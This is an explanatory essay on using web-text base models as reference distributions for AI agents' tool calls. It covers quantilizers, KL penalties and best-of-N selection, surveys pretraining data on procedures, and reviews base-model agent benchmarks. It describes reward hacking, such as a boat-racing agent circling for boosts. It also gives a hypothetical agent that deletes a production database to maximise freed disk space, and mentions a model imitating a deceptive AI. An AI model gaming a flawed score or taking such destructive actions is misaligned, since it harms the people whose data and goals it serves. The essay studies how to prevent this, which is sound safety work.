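# Web-text priors as references for tool calls, code execution and agent action sequences

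## How a model of text becomes a reference for actions

A reference distribution is a pattern of ordinary behaviour that designers keep an AI system close to while optimizing it for a goal. This is useful because the goals designers write down are usually incomplete, and a system that maximizes an incomplete goal can score highly in ways nobody intended. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a learning system for the boat-racing game Coastrunners that drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Restricting a system to actions that have a fair probability under a trusted pattern of behaviour rules out many of the strangest solutions.

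Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in web documents and public code, before any training as an assistant. The probabilities this model assigns to continuations are its web-text prior. When developers later train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, they often penalize it for drifting from a fixed reference model, either the base model or a descendant of it. This practice developed with models that wrote summaries and answered questions, whose outputs resembled their training data. Language models now also run programs, call web services and carry out plans of many steps. It is a separate question whether a prior over text carries any information about which of those actions are normal or safe.

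### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To make it act, a developer connects it to a harness, a program that passes text to the model and executes the commands in the model's output. The harness first gives the model the user's instruction and a set of tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model generates a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness executes the call and appends the result, called an observation, to the text so far. The model generates its next call from this longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces a final answer. The whole sequence of calls and observations is called a trajectory.

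Suppose an administrator instructs an agent to free disk space on a server, and the only tool runs shell commands. The model first calls `df -h`, which lists how full each disk is, and the output shows the partition for `/var` at 97 percent. It then calls `du -h --max-depth=2 /var` to measure the directories there, and the output lists 18 gigabytes of system logs and 41 gigabytes belonging to a PostgreSQL database. The model could next run `journalctl --vacuum-time=7d`, which removes archived logs older than a week, or `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql`, which destroys the database. A score that counts only gigabytes freed would rank destroying the database higher, because it frees more than twice as much space.

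In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write an agent's history as alternating actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. A predictive model gives the probability of the next action given everything that came before. The notation does not require the predictor to have learned from actions. A tool call is a string, and a language model assigns a probability to every string, so a model of web documents can serve as the reference without any change to the formulas.

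### Quantilizers and their guarantee

The clearest theory of how a reference helps comes from *Quantilizers* (2016) by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. The paper proposed an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and samples at random from that fraction. It draws from the top tenth when q = 0.1 and imitates the reference when q = 1. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can only use actions the reference might have produced. MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), suggests a reference built from human behaviour, which gives more weight to actions a person is more likely to take.

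The guarantee follows from one inequality. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the reference and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away nine tenths of the probability and scaling up what remains makes any surviving action at most ten times as likely as before, and in general

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, a number that is never negative and that nobody needs to know. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. Replacing each Q(a) by the larger D(a)/q gives

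expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q.

If a reference does harm once in 100,000 tasks and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does harm at most once in 1,000 tasks. It reaches that limit only in the worst case, where every harmful action scores well enough to land in the top hundredth. If the reference does harm once in 100 tasks, the same calculation gives a limit of one harm per task, which guarantees nothing. The bound also applies only to a single draw, and an agent that quantilizes again at every step of a long task can multiply the factor of 100 with each step.

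Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy for anyone who wants this kind of protection without knowing the costs. A strategy that puts much more weight on some action than the reference does loses that protection if the action turns out to be the costly one. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) gives a second formulation, which treats the score as an estimate of the true goal that is accurate on average across the reference distribution but possibly very wrong elsewhere. The score can be wildly wrong about a command that the reference almost never produces and still be accurate in this sense, because that command contributes almost nothing to the average.

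Carey examined when the guarantee applies by splitting the designer's true goal into an explicit score and a hidden remainder. If the demonstrations' expected hidden loss is at most k, and the hidden part can only subtract from the score, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its explicit score minus k/q. The disk example fits the second condition well enough, since the hidden part is mostly the value of whatever the command destroys. Carey proved that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee when the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad. When hidden losses are bounded, either imitation or plain maximization does better than anything in between.

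Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the true aim was to stay up and travel. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learner scored well on the flawed measure but badly on the true one, where the quantilizers beat it. The quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The references were recordings of people playing the same games with the same controls, including 3,835 attempts at the hopping task. A web-text prior has no such direct connection to the actions it is supposed to grade.

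The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this theory appeared, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Best-of-N sampling is closely related and easy to build. A program draws N outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can win only if it is drawn, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N, and the cost bound still holds with N in place of 1/q. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens as N grows when the score is only a proxy for the true reward. Under their assumptions, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or has a single turning point. In the case they call reward hacking, it rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions,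 where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Their reference is typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples, rather than the raw web-text prior. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a diagnosis close to Taylor's, that best-of-N becomes vulnerable when the scoring model is accurate only on typical samples from the reference.

The same thing happens with physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and reports that larger N increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. With N fixed at 75, the paper also tests softer selection, which spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates. Without selection, the policy completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Some softer settings improved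 on that by about 8 to 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model near its reference by a penalty instead of a cut-off. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for a policy π and a reference π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over outputs x drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for x divided by the reference's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the usual training objective as expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the reference probability of each output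 by exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. The paper interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence. An improbable output can become common if its reward is high enough, but an output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

A quantilizer always stays within a known KL divergence of its reference. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so no log-ratio exceeds ln(1/q), and neither does their average. For q = 0.01 that comes to 4.6 nats. It is tempting to run the argument backwards and conclude that a policy within 4.6 nats of its reference enjoys the quantilizer's cost bound. It does not. Go back to the reference that does harm once in 100,000 tasks, and imagine a policy that behaves exactly like it except that harmful outcomes now make up 46 percent of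 the total. Its divergence is

0.46 × ln(0.46 / 0.00001) + 0.54 × ln(0.54 / 0.99999) ≈ 4.6 nats.

So a KL limit set at the same distance that holds a quantilizer to one harm in 1,000 tasks allows harm in nearly half of them. The quantilizer caps every ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference's, whereas a KL limit caps only the average logarithm of those ratios, and a logarithm grows slowly. A policy would use its whole KL allowance on harm only if the reward favored harm, but the penalty is needed only when the reward is flawed.

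Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can make the expected value of any such quantity as large as one likes while keeping its KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as one likes, by producing extreme values a tiny fraction of the time. For light-tailed quantities, a small divergence keeps the expected value close to the reference's. They examined two open-source reward models and found mostly evidence of light tails. The harm from mistakes in server administration may be heavy-tailed, since most mistakes waste a few minutes and a few wipe out a company's records.

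### From token probabilities to the probability of an action

Both methods need the probability of an action under the reference, but a language model gives probabilities for tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole command is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has probability one half, a 12-token command has a probability of about one in 4,000, and a 24-token command about one in 17 million. Long commands therefore look rare even when what they do is common, so a threshold on raw probability would penalize a safer command with a full path and a safety flag more than a short, risky one.

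Many strings also have the same effect. An agent can delete the directory `/var/log/old` with `rm -rf`, with the flags written separately as `rm -r -f`, with `find` and its `-delete` option, or with two lines of Python. The probability that the reference deletes the directory is the sum over all the strings that would do it, and nobody can list them all. The KL penalty applies to strings, not effects. Suppose the reference writes the joined flags nine times in ten and the separate flags once in ten. A policy that always writes them separately incurs a KL penalty of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for a change that makes no difference to the server. This is half the 4.6 nats in the earlier example. The quantilizer's inequality still holds when strings are grouped by effect, because summing both sides leaves the factor 1/q unchanged. However, its ranking still has to treat equivalent strings alike.

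Format also affects how probable an action is under the base model. On a web page, a shell command usually appears on its own line, perhaps after a dollar sign. In a tool call, it may sit inside a JSON object, a common structured data format, with a field for the tool's name and a backslash before every quotation mark in the command. If a base model would produce a well-formed call only one time in twenty at a given point, a policy that always produces one diverges from the base model by at least ln 20, or about 3 nats, at that step, whatever the command is. A developer can avoid this by having the harness supply the fixed parts of the call and scoring only the command. Even then, the command's probability depends on all the preceding text, including tool definitions. For example, the probability of the same `rm` command can differ depending on whether the preceding text reads like a tutorial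 or a production server log.

The divergence that Cohen and colleagues use multiplies together the probabilities of the actions, but not those of the observations, and takes the worst case over what the environment might return. Leaving out the observations makes sense because the policy doesn't control the wording of an error message. But the policy does influence which messages it will see, and the reference then has to give sensible probabilities for actions that follow observations that may resemble nothing in its training text.

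### Three meanings of "normal"

People who trust a reference because it represents normal behaviour can mean quite different things by the word.

A likely action can mean one that is likely under web text. That likelihood depends on what people write, and they write about some commands much more often than they run them. For example, a manual has to print a command to warn against it. Conversely, a company's own clean-up script, which its staff run every night, may appear in no public document, so a web-text prior will give it a tiny probability.

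Another meaning is that competent operators commonly take the action. This is closer to the reference of human actions in MIRI's summary. But operators act on what they know. An experienced administrator who deletes a directory has often checked that nothing uses it, and much of that checking doesn't appear in the command. A model can match how often administrators delete directories without doing the check that made the deletion safe.

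An action can also be normal in the sense that it does no harm in the system's current state. Clearing week-old logs is standard advice and routine practice, but on a server that an intruder broke into last month, it destroys evidence of the break-in. Harm can therefore depend on facts about the system that neither written advice nor routine practice reflects.

The quantilizer's guarantee requires a low expected cost under the reference, and none of these properties ensures that. An action's likelihood in text doesn't measure its cost. Operators' habits are a better guide, but only if the agent works in similar conditions with similar knowledge. Even knowing that one action is harmless in the present state is not enough, because the expected cost averages over everything the reference might do in every state the agent might meet, and it includes later consequences. Deleting an old backup,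 for example, does no harm until the main disk fails. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that a quantilizer "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution", and adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Quantilizing a prompted language model

In the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considered using a language model directly as the reference. Jermyn observed that nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution of actions, but one could train a model on human writing and prompt it with a statement that a good person wants to accomplish a given task, followed by the opening of that person's account of how they intend to do it. Sampling several such accounts and keeping the best would approximate a quantilizer. The output is a description of a plan.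 Turning it into a command on a particular machine is a separate step, which the prompt does nothing to ensure.

Jermyn doubted that the scheme would add much safety. With q near 1, the output is about as safe and as capable as an ordinary good person's plan. Lowering q selects plans that are less likely under the reference and whose authors are more capable and less familiar. In the worst case, the model could imitate a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant human scientist. Optimizing this way also takes many samples. Selecting the top fraction q yields log₂(1/q) bits of optimization and takes about 1/q samples, so at q = 0.01 a hundred samples yield fewer than seven bits. Jermyn thought the same computation would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer.

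A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when the training distribution is safe and the task does not require hard filtering. The commenter said they were never meant to make generative models safer, and expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than weaknesses that come from an unsafe training distribution. This reply seems right, but it means someone has to measure how safe the reference is. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reference does harm less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a single harm, in conditions like those the agent will face. Another commenter noted that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Strictly, the average cost under the reference only has to be finite, but when rare and enormous losses dominate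 that average, even 300,000 trials without harm are weak evidence about it.

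## What pretraining text contains about actions

A web-text prior's predictions about actions depend on how actions appear in its source documents. Some documents, such as terminal logs that show each command with its output, record actions. Others, such as tutorials that list the commands to run, describe them. An agent's trajectory is a record, but most measurements of pretraining text cover descriptions.

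### How much of the web describes procedures

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens by topic and into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained on labels from larger models. Tutorials, a category that includes recipes, made up 3.6 percent of the corpus, compared with 22.9 percent for personal blogs, 11.5 percent for product pages and 9.0 percent for news articles. Pages mainly about software development made up a little over 2 percent. None of the 24 formats is meant for terminal sessions or logs, so these would have to go under a format such as documentation or structured data.

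A page's main format is a poor guide to the instructions it contains in passing, since a personal blog can explain how to reset a router. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, used a classifier to look for multi-step procedures in about 250,000 random segments of Ultra-FineWeb, a quality-filtered web corpus. About 14 percent of the segments contained an explicit multi-step procedure. The labelling prompt covers operations "involving the use of an APP, website, computer, or other machine", and gives robots and elevators as examples. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, then labelled the positive segments by platform, domain and type of task.

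That figure measures the share of segments rather than the share of text, so a long article counts in full if a few of its lines explain how to change a setting. Operating an elevator should count, but chopping vegetables by hand should not. A segment doesn't need to contain a command, name a tool or show a result. The researchers give the procedure for claiming hospital expenses as one example of suitable material.

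The figure is also sensitive to labelling errors, because most segments contain no procedure. If the classifier found every real procedure but also wrongly flagged one in 20 of the other segments, the true share would be about 9.5 percent, and a third of the flagged segments would be mistakes. The share also depends on the corpus. Wettig and colleagues found that two popular quality filters raised the share of tutorials from 3.6 percent to 5.1 and 6.7 percent. Ultra-FineWeb uses a different filter, but it may well contain more instructions than an unfiltered crawl.

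*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) allows another check. The study used GPT-4.1 to look for ordered procedures of any kind in up to 140,000 pages from each of six formats. GPT-4.1 found one in 87 percent of tutorials, 49 percent of question-and-answer forum pages, 34 percent of personal blogs and 29 percent of academic writing. For five of the six formats, we also know their share of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. Multiplying each share by the format's rate and adding the results suggests that about 15 percent of the corpus is text in these formats that contains a procedure, with half of that coming from blogs. This estimate is rough because it mixes shares of text with shares of pages, and because the 14 topics in *How2Everything* leave out software.

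Still, both counts show that written procedures are common on the web. The 15 percent includes recipes and yoga routines, and it covers formats that make up only two fifths of the corpus. A count limited to machines should be well below a count of all procedures. The two are close, which suggests that Xu and colleagues' classifier was too inclusive or that Ultra-FineWeb is unusually rich in technical pages.

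### Turning a document into a trajectory

Xu and colleagues note that these texts contain no explicit agent trajectories. They built a pipeline, GEM, to create trajectories from the texts, and its steps show how much a written procedure leaves out.

The pipeline first keeps only the segments the classifier flagged. A model then lists the steps in each segment and turns every step into a function with named arguments. The prompt specifies tools that read and write something like a database and that require authorization wherever a real system would. The model also puts the functions in order and fills in example arguments.

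Next, a larger model, GLM-4.6, writes the whole conversation in one pass, including the rules the assistant must follow, the user's requests, the tool calls and the tools' replies. No program executes the calls. The prompt requires at least three of five listed kinds of interaction, which include recovering from an error and handling a request that breaks a rule.

A further rewrite makes the trajectory harder, raising the average number of tool calls from 7.8 to 16.3 and of different tools used from 5.0 to 8.6. The prompt for this stage requires at least one or two traps per trajectory. A program then checks the format, and another language model checks for invented arguments, false claims about what the tools can do, and contradictions.

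The researchers' full example starts from a web text about picture frames.

| Part of the trajectory | What the web text supplied | What a model added |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Framing a photograph | A customer with a 50 by 70 cm photograph for an exhibition |
| Rules | Size limits | A requirement to identify the customer first |
| Order of steps | How to measure for a frame | A sales process from sign-in to final order |
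| Tools | Products and measurements to base them on | Functions for signing in, calculating sizes, checking limits and placing orders |
| Arguments | None specific to this customer | An email address, a choice of glass and a 3 cm border |
| Observations | None | A customer number, a calculated frame size and an error message |

The customer wants non-glare glass and a 3 cm border, which makes the frame 56 by 76 cm. The simulated tool replies that this exceeds the maximum for non-glare glass. The assistant gives the limit as 60 by 70 cm but says that the 76 cm height is within it. It then says that a 2 cm border would work, for a frame of 54 by 74 cm. That is still too tall, and because the photograph alone is 70 cm tall, any border would exceed the limit. A working size check would have rejected the suggestion. In GEM, a model writes both the assistant's words and the tool's replies, so the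 only safeguard is another model reading the text.

Even the order of steps came partly from the model here. The original text covers frames, measuring and size limits, and the model added a complete sales process around them. The pipeline could keep more of the original order if its source were a step-by-step software guide, but the observations are invented in both cases.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated web text mainly as static knowledge when they built AgentFounder, a research agent from Alibaba. The text supplied facts for questions but not the actions for answering them. They broke it into statements about people, places and organizations, then used models to combine these into difficult questions and to write a plan and a first tool call for each one. Another model judged whether the call was likely to find the needed facts. The method was cheap because it ran no searches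 at this stage.

### What written procedures leave out

For the agent that has to free disk space on a server, a good guide would include both `du` and `journalctl --vacuum-time=7d`, probably in a sensible order. It could not include that this server keeps 41 gigabytes of customer records under `/var`. A guide has to work for thousands of readers, so its author leaves out the state of any particular machine or covers it with a phrase such as "if you no longer need these files".

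Chang and colleagues built a test set from web procedures but discarded tasks carried out in websites, apps and terminals. Correctness there depends on things like what is on the screen and which buttons exist, so they could not tell whether the steps were right without running them. The web procedures closest to tool calls were therefore among the hardest to check from text alone.

Pretraining text usually omits the output of each command. A tutorial might show one sample, typically from a run that worked. An agent, however, picks its next command after reading the last result. A model that has seen `du` followed directly by a clean-up command has learned which commands go together, but not how the size of a directory should change the choice.

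People usually leave out failed attempts when they write up a procedure. An administrator may try four commands and publish only the last one. Forums are the main exception, because people go there with a command that has just failed. But a thread may end without anyone reporting whether the suggested fix worked. GEM has to prompt explicitly for errors and recoveries, and the resulting errors are ones to which the model assigns a high probability.

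Guides also tend to assume that the reader has permission. Someone who looks up how to delete a user account is presumably allowed to delete it, so the page doesn't need to mention permission. An agent, however, may hold an administrator's password while acting for someone with no right to make the change. `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights, so its presence shows that the command needs those rights but not that anyone approved it.

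Finally, a written procedure starts after someone has decided to act. An administrator who finds nothing safe to delete on a full disk and asks a colleague has acted well, but the result doesn't look like a tutorial. In numbered instructions, step 4 follows step 3, so a model trained on many such pages will assign a low probability to stopping after step 3.

That low probability is a serious problem for a quantilizer. The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q limits good actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose the right move is to stop and ask, and the reference does this once in 1,000 times. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can stop at most one time in ten, even if stopping gets the highest possible score. The rest of the time, it must choose actions more typical of the reference.

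Some guides on the web tell readers to make a backup or check a path before deleting anything, and a prior can learn some caution from such warnings. But a written warning covers only the dangers its author foresaw, and the reader still has to notice when it applies.

### Text written for agents

Since 2025, people have been publishing procedures for AI agents to follow, called skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, templates and reference files, that an agent reads before doing a particular kind of task. For *SPT*, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) collected 38,040 skill packages from ClawHub, a public repository, in May 2026. The packages contain 218,277 files and about 348 million tokens. About 36 percent concern code or software.

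Skills include some of what ordinary tutorials leave out. One example in the paper, for planning marketing experiments, has the agent read a specific background file, if it exists, before asking any questions, so the next action depends on the state of the machine. Skills can also specify when a method applies and which limits to respect. But they are instructions and don't record what happened when an agent followed them.

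In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection of 20.3 billion tokens for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Original web pages, PDFs and code account for 10.8 billion, or 53 percent. Another 7.7 billion are questions, answers and trajectories that a model wrote from those documents. The last 1.8 billion, or 9 percent, are "native trajectories", built from tool definitions instead of documents.

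The word "native" can mislead, because these trajectories have the format of an agent's work but are not a sample of what people or agents do on real systems. Models from the GPT-5 family wrote many of them. Others came from agents running in synthetic environments or from an existing collection of agent traces. The calls in the whole collection use 2.6 million different tool names, and each name appears only about three times on average. This variety may help a model cope with unfamiliar tools, but it is little evidence of how often competent operators use any particular one.

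Both groups tested their data by training models on it, and the results show what models can and cannot learn from descriptions. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on different parts of MidTool, then gave every copy the same training on tool-use examples. The benchmark in the table tests whether models call functions correctly, and its multi-turn section requires several rounds of calls.

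| Mid-training data | Overall score | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 15.5% |
| Original documents only | 42.3% | 13.9% |
| Documents and native trajectories | 47.6% | 18.8% |
| Documents and material that a model wrote from them | 44.7% | 21.0% |
| Complete mixture | 50.3% | 26.6% |

Training on the original documents alone raised the overall score slightly but lowered the multi-turn score. The largest multi-turn gain from a single addition came from material that a model had written from those documents. This suggests that the documents contain useful information about sequences of actions, but that the trained model learned more from it after another model had turned it into questions, answers and calls. Part of the gain could also come from having more training data.

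A result from Sun and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They mid-trained models on equal amounts of either skills or AgentBank, a collection of recorded agent trajectories, before the usual later training. The models trained on skills scored higher in all six comparisons, by 4 to 10 points on average across four tests of tool use. In one version of the experiment, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 53.5 points with skills, 44.1 with trajectories and 28.5 with no mid-training.

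Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that instructions written for agents can teach a model a good deal about choosing and calling tools, without any recorded runs. It does not establish that descriptions teach more than records, because the skills were much closer in subject to the tests than AgentBank was. Household tasks in simulated homes make up 44 percent of AgentBank, and only 11 percent of it involves code, shells or databases. The experiment also did not include long interactive tasks, where missing observations should matter most. Neither experiment measured whether the resulting actions were safe.

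### Rare records and plentiful descriptions

Researchers who build training data for agents often say that such data is scarce on the web. Xu and colleagues say that multi-turn tool-use trajectories are rarely found in the real world. Sun and colleagues write that "complete tool-use processes rarely appear in naturally collected corpora". Jiang and colleagues say that most knowledge about tools never appears as clean demonstrations. All three groups make these claims while introducing data meant to fill the gap, and none gives a count.

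Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hephaestus*, also start from the scarcity of agent data, but they give some figures. They searched a large web corpus for pages similar to tool documentation and recorded trajectories, and retrieved about 200 billion tokens. A model labelled a sample of 71,473 retrieved texts and judged 37,714 of them, or 53 percent, relevant to agents. After filtering, 80 billion tokens remained. The "relevant to agents" label covered documentation as well as trajectories, and the 53 percent is not an estimate for the web as a whole because the pages were chosen for their similarity to agent data.

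The claim that action sequences are nearly absent and the claim that they are present as descriptions can therefore both be true. Rough measurements show that descriptions are common. Records that alternate real commands with real output are probably much rarer, which fits the experience of people who have tried to collect them, but claims about how rare they are still lack measurements to support them.

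Such records are most likely to appear in terminal logs, notebooks with saved output, and issue threads where someone pastes a command, the error it produced and the next attempt. The 14 percent figure and the shares by format give no separate count of these sources. Shell scripts should also be counted separately, because they contain sequences of commands that people run, though without the output.

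Some of the scarcity may come from how developers clean their data. When Jiang and colleagues prepared the code for MidTool, they removed log files and converted notebooks to plain Python text. Such conversions normally keep the code and drop the saved output or reduce it to comments. These steps are reasonable ways to remove clutter, but they also remove records of what happened after a command ran, so a base model can have seen fewer of these records than the public web contains.

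Rare material could still matter. Suppose a careful search of 250,000 random segments found no real trajectories. We could then be 95 percent confident that trajectories make up fewer than about one segment in 83,000. FineWeb, a large public web corpus, has 15 trillion tokens, or 15 billion segments of 1,000 tokens each. At one in 83,000, it would still contain about 180,000 trajectories. A language model could learn from these how a terminal session usually continues, and it would apply this knowledge mainly when its input looked like a terminal session. The overall frequency of a kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts it in the right context.

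Public text about agents is also growing quickly. From snapshots of npm, a large public registry of software packages, Sun and colleagues counted 170,226 skills in February 2026 and 1,640,440 in June. They describe skills as human-written, but agents probably wrote many of them, given the nearly tenfold increase in four months. The count doesn't separate human-written skills from agent-written ones. Future crawls can pick up these packages, so a base model trained on a crawl from late 2026 may assign quite different probabilities to the same tool call than one trained on a crawl from 2023, even if neither developer deliberately added agent data.

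## How base models behave when made to act

In 2022, researchers began using language models to choose actions for robots and simulated characters. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues prompted models such as GPT-3 to break household tasks into steps. The steps often read sensibly, but many could not be carried out in a simulated home because the simulator did not recognize how they named actions or objects. The researchers therefore used another language model to match each step to the most similar available action. SayCan, a system built by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google (2022), also accounted for what the robot could do at that moment. A language model scored how likely each of the robot's skills was as the next step, and a separately trained value function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current situation. The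 robot performed the skill with the highest product of the two numbers. After a spilled drink, the language model might give picking up a sponge a high score, but only the value function could rule it out if no sponge was within reach.

An agent that works through a shell can often find out what is possible by running a command and reading the error. Researchers can therefore give a base model a real task and see how far it gets. But most harnesses are built for models tuned to follow instructions, and they use a system prompt, a chat format and a fixed syntax for tool calls. Without that tuning, a base model often produces text that the harness can't use.

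### Continuing a log

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, avoided this problem by treating the agent's work as a document for the model to continue. Their method, ASAP, writes the trajectory as a log. Each step has a Markdown heading, some free text about what to do next, and then a shell command and its output, marked off by XML tags. The model generates text until it finishes a command. The harness then runs the command, appends the output and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps.

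To start the log, the researchers copied in the first three steps of an instruction-tuned model's trajectory on the same task, such as listing the project's files or opening a relevant one. They checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, and stopped at three because longer excerpts began to include parts of it. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the harness rejects the submission once, with a hint that an edit is needed. If the model repeats a command, the harness returns a hint to try a different approach. If the model makes the same mistake again, the run ends.

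The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real software projects. An agent edits the project's code and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. ASAP left the weights of all six open-weight base models unchanged. Their success rates per attempt ranged from 7.1 to 37.7 percent with a harness called SWE-agent, and from 4.0 to 39.2 percent with one called OpenHands.

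Few of the models were consistent. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solved 24 percent of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, but none in all eight. MiMo-V2.5, the best model with that harness, solved 59 percent at least once and 16 percent every time. Even occasional success matters in a reference, because optimization can make rare actions common, including harmful ones.

The format of the log made a large difference. Qin and colleagues gave two models the same 100 problems in four formats, with three attempts at each problem.

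| Format | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

With the same weights and the same problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved almost eight times as many problems in the mixed format as in JSON. A measurement of how often a base model takes some action is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the format the model had to write the action in. This is a problem for using a base model as a reference, because many agents write their tool calls in JSON, and training would then compare the agent with the base model in the format where the base model performs worst.

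The borrowed steps mattered less than the format. Qwen3.5-35B solved 24 percent of the sample with no borrowed steps and 33 percent with three, while MiMo-V2.5 rose from 28 to 42 percent. Borrowing the steps from a different tuned model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

The logs also show that base models do badly at responding to failed tests and submitting finished solutions. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 tested their changes in 86 and 77 percent of runs, respectively. After a test failed, however, they made a valid further edit only 32 and 28 percent of the time, compared with 64 and 57 percent for the tuned versions. They explicitly submitted a finished solution in 21 and 27 percent of runs, compared with 52 and 89 percent for the tuned versions. Part of the gap may come from the harness, since the tuned versions ran in the ordinary SWE-agent harness, but written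 procedures also tend to leave out how to respond to a failure and when to stop.

### Before and after trajectory data

Developers now often add agent trajectories to pretraining, so this data may account for a good part of the six models' scores. Qin and colleagues could examine this more closely in a model they had trained themselves, because they knew when they had added trajectories to its training data. The first stage used general data and a context of 8,000 tokens, the amount of text the model could take in at once. The second stage used a higher-quality mixture that included questions, answers and instruction-following examples, but no agent trajectories. The third stage introduced trajectory-like data and extended the context to 32,000 tokens.

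The share of valid tool calls rose from 80 percent at the end of the first stage to 97 percent at the end of the second, so the model could write valid calls before it had seen any trajectory data. But only 36 percent of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and 10.15 percent solved the problem. After the third stage, those shares rose to 64 and 27.30 percent, and the model got stuck repeating commands much less often. Two further stages, with more trajectories and longer contexts, raised the success rate only to 30.65 percent.

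The experiment can't show whether the trajectories caused the jump from 10 to 27 percent, because the third stage also introduced a longer context. A log with several source files and test outputs can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. To run the second-stage model on such logs, the researchers had to stretch its context mathematically beyond the length it had trained on. The model may have failed because it handled long logs badly, rather than because it lacked examples of agents at work. It had also seen less data overall. Separating these causes would require training one copy with long documents but no trajectories, and another with both. Qin and colleagues didn't run this comparison, though they acknowledge that the third stage changed both the context length and the training data.

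The 10.15 percent figure is still useful because it is the closest available measure of how well a model can act on the basis of general text and code, although the training mixture included instruction-following examples and a tuned agent had written the first three steps of each log. It also shows that a model can be much better at syntax than at choosing actions. A reference model could therefore give high probability to well-formed calls and still be poor at choosing the right one.

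### Models that solve nothing on their own

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Nvidia, got much worse results from base models in *Before They Can Solve*. They ran six of them on SWE-bench Verified with only the problem statement to start from. Five solved no problems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose tuned version solves 80.6 percent. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2 percent.

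These results are compatible with ASAP's. Qwen3.5-35B is the only model that both teams ran from start to finish, and under ASAP it solved 24 percent of the 100-problem sample with no borrowed steps. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two teams' results in a sample that small. Qin and colleagues did not test the five models that scored zero, so it is unknown how they would do with a friendlier format and a few hints. Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5-35B did better because it was more familiar with the format of agent interactions, rather than better at coding.

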